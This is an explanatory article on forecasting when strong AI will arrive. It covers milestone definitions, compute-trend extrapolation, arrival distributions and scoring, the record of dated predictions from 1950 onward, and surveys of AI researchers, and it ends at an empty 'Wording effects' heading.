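# Forecasting the arrival of strong AI within five to ten years: methods, track record and use in planning

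## What is forecast, and how a probability of arrival is stated

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and how likely it is to do so by a given date. Most forecasts concern strong AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most cognitive work. Much of the literature uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing. Computer scientists have published dated predictions since the 1950s. Forecasters now also poll researchers, run prediction platforms, extrapolate trends and build mathematical models. Governments, companies and individuals use the results to decide what to prepare for, and how soon.

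Published forecasts of when strong AI will arrive differ widely. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2116. The forecasts were made three eventful years apart, and the forecasters disagree about AI, but part of the gap arises because they were forecasting different events.

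### Milestones

The question "When will strong AI arrive?" cannot be answered as it stands, because "most cognitive work" has no precise threshold. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a mountain. They can sensibly talk about being inside it while they plan the route, but once they are in the thickening mist, they cannot name the step at which they entered. Ord thinks AI has already reached this unclear stage. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the frontier models available then already counted as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar higher, grants that the point is debatable.

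So forecasters first choose a milestone. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, mostly replaces the term AGI with a series of narrower terms for increasingly capable AI. One of the first is the Automated Coder (AC). An AI system qualifies as an AC if a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test imagines placing the system in the company as it is today and removing every human coder. Coding should then go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, with the system using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

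A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must do all that and also decide which experiments are worth running. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the point where a company would choose its automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A higher milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), requires an AI to match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. In the 2025 model, a TED-AI with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The milestones have a clear order because coding is part of AI research, which is itself cognitive work.

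The survey milestones are more demanding. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks such as jury service for which being human is an intrinsic advantage. "Every task" includes wiring a house as well as proving a theorem. Their other milestone, full automation of labour, requires that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, the two milestones should be reached at about the same time. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, which suggests that the wording of a question can greatly affect the forecast.

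HLMI also has an older meaning. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for AI that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. TED-AI would easily meet this much lower standard, but HLMI under the newer definition is harder to achieve than TED-AI. A reader who sees "HLMI by 2040" has to check which definition the writer used.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so it cannot be ranked with the other definitions by capability. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most systems that met the other definitions would probably qualify, but AI that sped up science enormously and could do little else might also transform society without coming near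 HLMI. Transformative AI could therefore arrive well before TED-AI.

### Existing, in use, and visible in the statistics

A forecaster who has chosen a milestone still has to say what counts as reaching it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It later becomes part of widely used products and workflows, and later still begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right.

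Some questions concern a point even before the first stage. In their survey, Grace and colleagues called an individual task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible before any system does it. Karnofsky's two definitions of transformative AI fall at different stages. The rough definition requires an actual transition, which is the third stage, but the more detailed one is met if AI *could* do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs at about what people cost. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other.

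The length of these gaps is disputed. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, so Sarma and colleagues advise against assuming that the old lags will hold. The stages of different milestones may also overlap. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that it will take less than four years to get from AI that can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human minds in nine out of ten fields. He expects the second kind to exist before the first has finished spreading through the economy.

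The stage that matters depends on who is using the forecast. A security agency needs the earliest date, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it. A ministry of labour can watch the third stage as it happens and adjust.

### From a trend to a date

Many forecasts start from a quantity that has grown steadily, most commonly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports on its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, and a factor of about 10,000 in total. Developers achieved this growth by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and using better chips.

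Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. A laboratory that spends 10²⁵ operations with methods three times as efficient as a reference method has 3 × 10²⁵ effective operations. Nobody knows the efficiency gain well. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess of tenfold growth a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that would make effective compute grow 50-fold a year, or anywhere from 10-fold to 250-fold across that interval. The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same factor at every scale, which is not always true. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times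 as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent gain from better algorithms therefore depends on scale, and would shrink if developers stopped scaling up.

Extrapolation by doubling time turns such growth into a date. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and has to grow by a factor *F*, the wait is *d* × log₂*F* months. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a best guess that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. That is 13.3 doublings, which take 28 months at 50-fold growth a year and four years at 10-fold growth. If the true requirement were ten times higher, the wait at the faster pace would be only seven months longer,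 whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion.

Forecasters apply the same arithmetic to other quantities, such as time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The results hold only if the pace of growth stays the same. Growth may slow, as it did for the computing power of newly sold AI chips, which grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. AI that speeds up AI research would tend to raise the pace. The AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By that rule, the growth trend in training compute since 2020 would last until the early 2030s.

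### Arrival distributions

Because the growth rates and the threshold are both uncertain, an extrapolation should give a range of dates. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is a simple example. It uses investment and hardware prices to calculate how many operations a developer can afford each year, then adjusts for progress in algorithms to get effective operations. It compares these with the uncertain threshold to give the probability that someone trains transformative AI by each year. Other modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They run a model many times with inputs drawn at random from probability distributions, and count how often the milestone falls in each year.

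An arrival distribution gives, for each future date, the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by then. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A distribution can come directly from a person's judgement. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, and averaged the resulting curves.

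These distributions usually have a long tail on the late side. In December 2025 Eli Lifland put the arrival of an Automated Coder at mid-2032 in the median, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance only by 2085. The curve of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo for TED-AI, as Forethought reproduced it in March 2026, peaked in 2028, yet gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. Its median was 2030 and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord remarks that "4 years", the distance to the median, would strike almost everyone as "between 3 and 5 years", which is nothing like what Kokotajlo believed. (Kokotajlo has since moved much earlier, as a co-author of the November forecast.)

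The same information can be stated as a hazard rate, the probability of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ. A rising hazard means the forecaster thinks the milestone is getting closer, and a falling one often means they suspect the current approach is missing something if it has not worked by some date.

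Many forecasts are also conditional on a stated assumption. Grace and colleagues told respondents forecasting HLMI to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". When Lifland and colleagues say that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an unconditional probability, one has to weight each case by its likelihood. Suppose the chance of arrival is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%. The overall chance of arrival is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If governments slow AI down, a forecast that assumed they would not is neither right nor wrong.

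### Scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak virtue, because someone who answers "30%" to every question in a set where 30% come true is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which ones. The usual remedy comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century over how to verify their work, largely for want of an agreed scale of goodness. The Brier score, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

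Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of events, *f* is the probability given to each, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gave 92% to something that happened and 34% to something that did not scores (0.0064 + 0.1156)/2 = 0.061. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and saying 30% every time, as above, scores 0.21.

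Strong AI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasters have no series of arrivals to average over. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can score their record on nearer questions, but good calibration on those does not guarantee good calibration on an event without precedent.

### Two forecasters with the same median

Suppose two people agree on the milestone, the stage and the assumptions, and both give a median arrival date ten years away. The first thinks a missing discovery could come in any year, with no sign beforehand, and so assumes a constant hazard. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years then requires a hazard of 6.7% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/10)), which gives a 29% chance of arrival within five years (1 − 0.5^(5/10)).

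The second is extrapolating a trend towards a threshold and might be wrong about the wait by some factor in either direction. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, expresses this. If the median wait is ten years and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.5, there is about a two in three chance that the wait will be between 6 and 16.5 years. The chance of arrival within five years is Φ((ln 5 − ln 10)/0.5) = Φ(−1.39), or 8%, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

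| | Constant hazard | Lognormal, spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 5 years | 29% | 8% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Arrival within 20 years | 75% | 92% |
| Hazard in year 3 | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Hazard in year 10 | 6.7% | 14% |
| 80% interval | 1.5 to 33 years | 5.3 to 19 years |
| Median further wait, if nothing has arrived after 5 years | 10 years | 5.5 years |

The last row shows that if five years pass without arrival, the first forecaster's median is as far away as before, while the second forecaster's is only about half as far away. Those five years would also do little to settle who was right. Arrival within them would favour the first forecaster by 3.5 to 1, but its absence would favour the second by only 1.3 to 1.

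Real forecasts can fall between the two in the table. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, twelve years after the essay, and he gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. With the same median, a constant hazard would give 25%, and a lognormal with a spread of 0.5 would give 4%. For a project that is worthwhile only if strong AI does not arrive within five years, the risk is more than three times as high under the first forecast in the table as under the second, although both have a median of ten years. Planning such a project therefore requires the probability of arrival within five years, which cannot be worked out from the median alone.

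## Dated predictions of machine intelligence, 1950 to 2015, and how they fared

Most early forecasters of machine intelligence named a date but gave no probability, so we can't measure how well calibrated they were. But most of the dates have passed, and many forecasters explained their reasoning, so we can see which kinds of reasoning did well.

### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer in writing and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 computers would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

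Turing based his date on estimates of storage and labour. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used very little of the brain's capacity. He said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ digits. Storage of 10⁷ digits was already practicable, and he considered existing machines fast enough, so the remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years could write about 1.1 billion (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50). He hoped for a quicker way, and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

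Computers had more than enough storage by 1998, when the roboticist Hans Moravec noted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that the newest supercomputers could have a trillion bytes of memory, 8,000 times what Turing had asked for. A program that could pass his test took longer to develop. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a simplified version of the test in which people chatted with one partner and judged whether it was human. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with the best prompt, against 22% for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Later experiments from the same university, UC San Diego, used Turing's three-party arrangement. According to the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona, and 36% of the time when it was not.

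Turing's prediction was about 25 years too early, which is good compared with later predictions. He was also right that teaching a machine would work better than writing its whole program by hand.

### The founders of the field

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. Simon's evidence was a handful of working programs that found proofs in logic, learned to tell an O from an A, played checkers or composed counterpoint. He warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk.

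The chess prediction came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer's help in 1976, nine years after the deadline, but they devised the argument and the computer worked through the cases. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to score. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, for the same reasons.

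Simon also made a bolder prediction, that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for an Open Philanthropy review of past AI forecasts, traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage concerns what each side does relatively best, so people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. The prediction failed as a statement about what machines could do by 1980.

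In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989, provided that it came within a century. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His milestones varied, but each central date was 16 to 24 years away when he gave it.

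The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky may never have made the most quoted prediction of the period. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at Stanford, quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name (it was Shakey), called Alan Turing "Ronald", and suggested that the robot might explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that AI would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record that Muehlhauser found of his endorsing it is from 1981.

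Minsky was too optimistic in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" "within a generation". According to Muehlhauser's sources, some early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect, and that learning how people think would take a few years. They had a few programs that did small things well and assumed that the remaining work would be similar. By 1982, *Fortune* had reported a name for this mistake, the "first-step fallacy".

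### Dates from the price of computing

Moravec thought the founders' computers were far too weak. He estimated the brain's processing power and extended the trend in hardware until it reached that level. His 1998 estimate starts from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

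Moravec had previously predicted much earlier dates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the computer in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Between 1974 and 1998 his estimate of the brain rose a hundredfold. On his 1974 chart, transistor prices were falling a hundredfold every decade, so the higher estimate adds only ten years. Most of the delay came from assuming a smaller budget, because at the same rate the price would take more than thirty years to fall from a few billion dollars to $1,000, the figure he used in 1998.

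The 1974 forecast depended on an Apollo programme for AI, which never came. The 1998 hardware forecast did well. Graphics cards costing about $1,000 reached 10¹⁴ operations a second, at the low precision that AI programs use, in the first half of the 2020s. But Moravec also assumed that nobody would devote even a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitating one human, and AI companies have since spent far more than that on training single models. He gave a later date for the intelligence itself, predicting in *Rise of the Robots* that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

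In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) based his forecast of superhuman intelligence largely on the same hardware trend. He wrote that it would come within thirty years, and that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 date has not yet passed.

In a 1999 book quoted in *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $4,000 computer would match the brain by 2019. He put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and his date was earlier than Moravec's. In 2019, an Apple iMac Pro costing over $10,000 performed about 1.1 × 10¹³ calculations a second, roughly 1/1,800 of the speed he predicted.

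Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence has fared better. In 2005 he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, and he has a bet that one will by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out his reasoning, which relied on brain scanning as well as hardware. He argued that the resolution of scans was doubling every year and that models of the brain would follow. GPT-4.5 has since passed a short version of the test, so his date looks about right, but he was wrong about the method, because nobody built GPT-4.5 by reverse-engineering a brain.

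Assessments of Kurzweil's wider record differ. *Futurist predictions*, by the programmer Dan Luu, questions an often repeated claim of 86% accuracy. For Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), a panel graded the predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 for twenty years later. According to Slashdot, the panel found 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality. Some predictions were hard to grade. The assessors disagreed most about whether computation was now "everywhere", so that a student not having a computer was rarely an issue. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found imprecise wording to be one of the main obstacles to learning from old long-range forecasts in general.

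### Called impossible or remote, then done

People also underestimated machines. Turing listed things his contemporaries said a machine would never do, including learning from experience and using words properly. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow thing. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have it. He also seems to have argued that machine learning was impossible, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play checkers.

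The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's record is harder to judge. Muehlhauser judges that his 1965 critique of the AI methods of the day was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with those methods, so his claims were bad forecasts if read literally.

Experts on hardware made similar mistakes. Moravec reports that in the mid-1970s, when components were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles explaining why chips could not shrink much further. By 1996, when features were nearing 0.1 micrometres, major newspapers were again reporting concerns that progress might end within a decade. The obstacles the engineers listed were real, but research laboratories already had solutions to many of them.

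The AI blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. AI researchers had forecast 2026 for a program that could write simple sorting algorithms in Python, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates the achievement to 2021.

Of the early sceptics' forecasts, that of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has held up best. In 1963 he wrote that simulating the brain's networks of neurons had a "long-range future" but would probably yield nothing spectacular for a decade or two. He based this on the difference in size between the largest simulated networks, which had a few thousand neurons, and the brain, which he estimated had ten billion.

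### The database of 95 predictions

A list of famous predictions overrepresents the embarrassing ones. To get a fuller sample, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) collected 257 AI predictions from literature published since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year they gave a 50% probability if they stated one, and the median expert's date for a collection of expert opinions. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, because such predictions were few and about evenly split between the two. This makes the predictions comparable, but it discards any uncertainty the predictors expressed and mixes different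 milestones.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations. The first is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death. The second is that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. They found some support for this, as 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Because the two groups looked almost identical, they concluded that expertise added nothing.

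That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. The research group AI Impacts pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. One column gave the method behind each prediction, and one of its eight possible values was "expert authority". It seems to have meant that the person had relied on an expert's intuition, often their own, without giving further reasons. Exactly 62 predictions carried that label. The supposed non-expert group was all the other predictions, including those by experts who had used a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

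Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictors' occupation, separating researchers who work specifically on general AI from other AI researchers:

| Predictors | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ a good deal, although the numbers in each are small. Every group except "everyone else" still favours dates about twenty years off, but less strongly. It is less clear whether this is a bias, since some date has to be the most popular. Armstrong and Sotala also found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, but this is also weak evidence. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, so the failures were bound to lean towards short intervals.

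The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of the collection and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people searching for forecasts belonged to overlapping networks, and a search among machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

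### Who predicts, and what gets published

The table's most optimistic group consists of people who chose to work on general AI. Someone who thinks a goal is centuries away is less likely to make a career of it, so the people best qualified to forecast AI are also unusually hopeful about it. What they publish is also selective, because a researcher who expects strong AI in 15 years has a reason to announce it, while one who has no idea usually writes about something else. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would progress. A 1972 survey that did ask 67 computer scientists found that 42% expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years.

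AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that drawing forecasts from an optimistic population makes the median about two decades earlier, and that using voluntary public statements instead of surveys makes it less than one decade earlier. These estimates are judgements based on sparse data. Effects of this size matter when interpreting forecasts from an AI company's staff, but they don't fully explain the founders' errors. Adding a full three decades to Simon's forecast of 1980 to correct for both effects gives 2010, which was still too early.

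### Does past failure predict future failure?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. People have since turned this complaint into an argument that experts have always said strong AI is about twenty years off and have always been wrong, so today's forecasters are wrong too.

It is an exaggeration to say that people have always wrongly predicted human-level AI. For the years between 1971 and 1992, the database has only three individual predictions of it, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on extrapolating computing power. The commercial boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules in a narrow field, and AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against overselling them. Most of the clear failures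 come from a few men in the 1950s and 1960s who knew one another's work. Counting Good's revisions as separate failures makes the record look longer but adds little evidence.

The predicted dates that have already passed will all have been wrong whether strong AI arrives in 2029 or in 2090, so these failures cannot by themselves favour one year over the other. They are evidence about the forecasters, and are relevant to a new forecast only to the extent that its author reasons as they did.

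That evidence is strong against unaided judgement. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts judge well when they get quick feedback, when the task repeats and when they can break it into parts. Someone guessing the date of strong AI from a general sense of the field gets no feedback, perhaps for a whole career. Good, for example, estimated "about twenty years" in 1959 and again in 1970. Such a forecast needs a much wider range than forecasters usually give it. The mistakes of Taube and the chip engineers are a reason to widen it on the early side as well.

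The argument is weaker against a model with measured inputs. In many fields, simple formulas built from experts' own criteria outperform the experts, and Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) came to a similar view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* after five case studies of AI predictions. One part of a model can also fail while the rest holds up, so others can see which part to fix. Moravec's extrapolation of computing prices held up for decades, but his guess at how much people would spend did not.

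A forecast based on a model can still rest on an unstated guess. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning money and steady work, from progress that needs a new insight. Grind is fairly predictable, but they thought any forecast of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, their example of an insight, would need far wider error bars. A forecaster who dates strong AI by the growth of computing power assumes that grind is enough, and in 2012 they found that many had given no argument for this. By 2000 computers had the storage Turing had asked for, but the program was still missing. Forecasts made today from training compute raise the same question. Forecasters can measure the growth rate, but how much compute will be enough is partly a judgement, and the earlier failures are still relevant to that judgement.

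## Surveys of AI researchers and how their forecasts were scored

People who publish a date for strong AI are self-selected and tend to be optimists. Survey researchers can reduce that bias by asking everyone in a defined group the same question. They can also ask for probabilities, which most early forecasters did not give.

### The surveys from 2012 to 2023

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI in its older, weaker sense (matching an ordinary worker in most jobs), assuming no major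 disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the 90% level, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages.

People from the general AI conferences had by far the highest response rate (65%, against 10% for the Greek association). Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that they made up 72 of the 170 respondents, while only 29 were from the most cited authors. This matters because the general AI group's median year for a 50% chance was 2040, while the most cited authors' was 2050.

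For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to all the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, rather than to a hand-picked group. They used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task, and asked a separate group about full automation of labour. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions.

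| Survey | Replies | HLMI: 10% by | HLMI: 50% by | Full automation: 10% by | Full automation: 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (weaker HLMI) | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | not asked | not asked |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed for six years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and found a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. They also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

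The 50% date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues had widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, but this does not seem to explain the shift, because respondents from the original two venues gave very similar answers to the rest. The 10% date, however, was later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, so researchers had become more confident that HLMI would come by mid-century but not that it would come very soon.

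Low response rates are a weakness of all these surveys. Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 in 2023 and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views would not be the only ones to answer. They also looked up a sample of those who had not replied. People in industry had responded at 61% of the average rate, so the survey underrepresents the companies that build the most capable systems. People with at least 1,000 citations had responded at 69% of the average rate, but neither citations nor time in the field had much effect on the HLMI forecasts.

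The 2023 survey appeared in a journal only in October 2025, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" that same October, and Sarma and colleagues were still treating the 2023 survey as the latest large one in early 2026. (A smaller kind of exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), collects forecasts every month.)

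### How the answers become one curve

In the AI Impacts surveys, half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to the three points each person provides.

A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually cannot match all three of a respondent's answers exactly. The analysts choose the parameters that minimise the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that this sometimes badly misrepresents a respondent's views. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The combined forecast barely changed, however, when Adamczewski used flexible curves that match every answer exactly.

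How the curves are combined matters much more. Grace and colleagues average all respondents' probabilities for each year, and the published date of 2047 is the year in which that mean reaches 50%, not the date given by the middle respondent. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35%, but the median is 10%.

In the actual data, the mean is above the median in the early years and below it later, so taking the mean gives a more spread-out forecast. The effect is most extreme for full automation of labour, where many respondents give a probability near zero for dates around 2080 to 2100 and many others give one near 100%. Because some respondents give very low probabilities even for dates centuries away, the mean does not reach 80% until 2843.

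Adamczewski's preferred analysis takes the median instead of the mean and pools the questions about tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the one most people quote from the same survey. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and picks it largely for convenience. There is no neutral way to combine the forecasts, and any single curve hides how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

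### Wording effects

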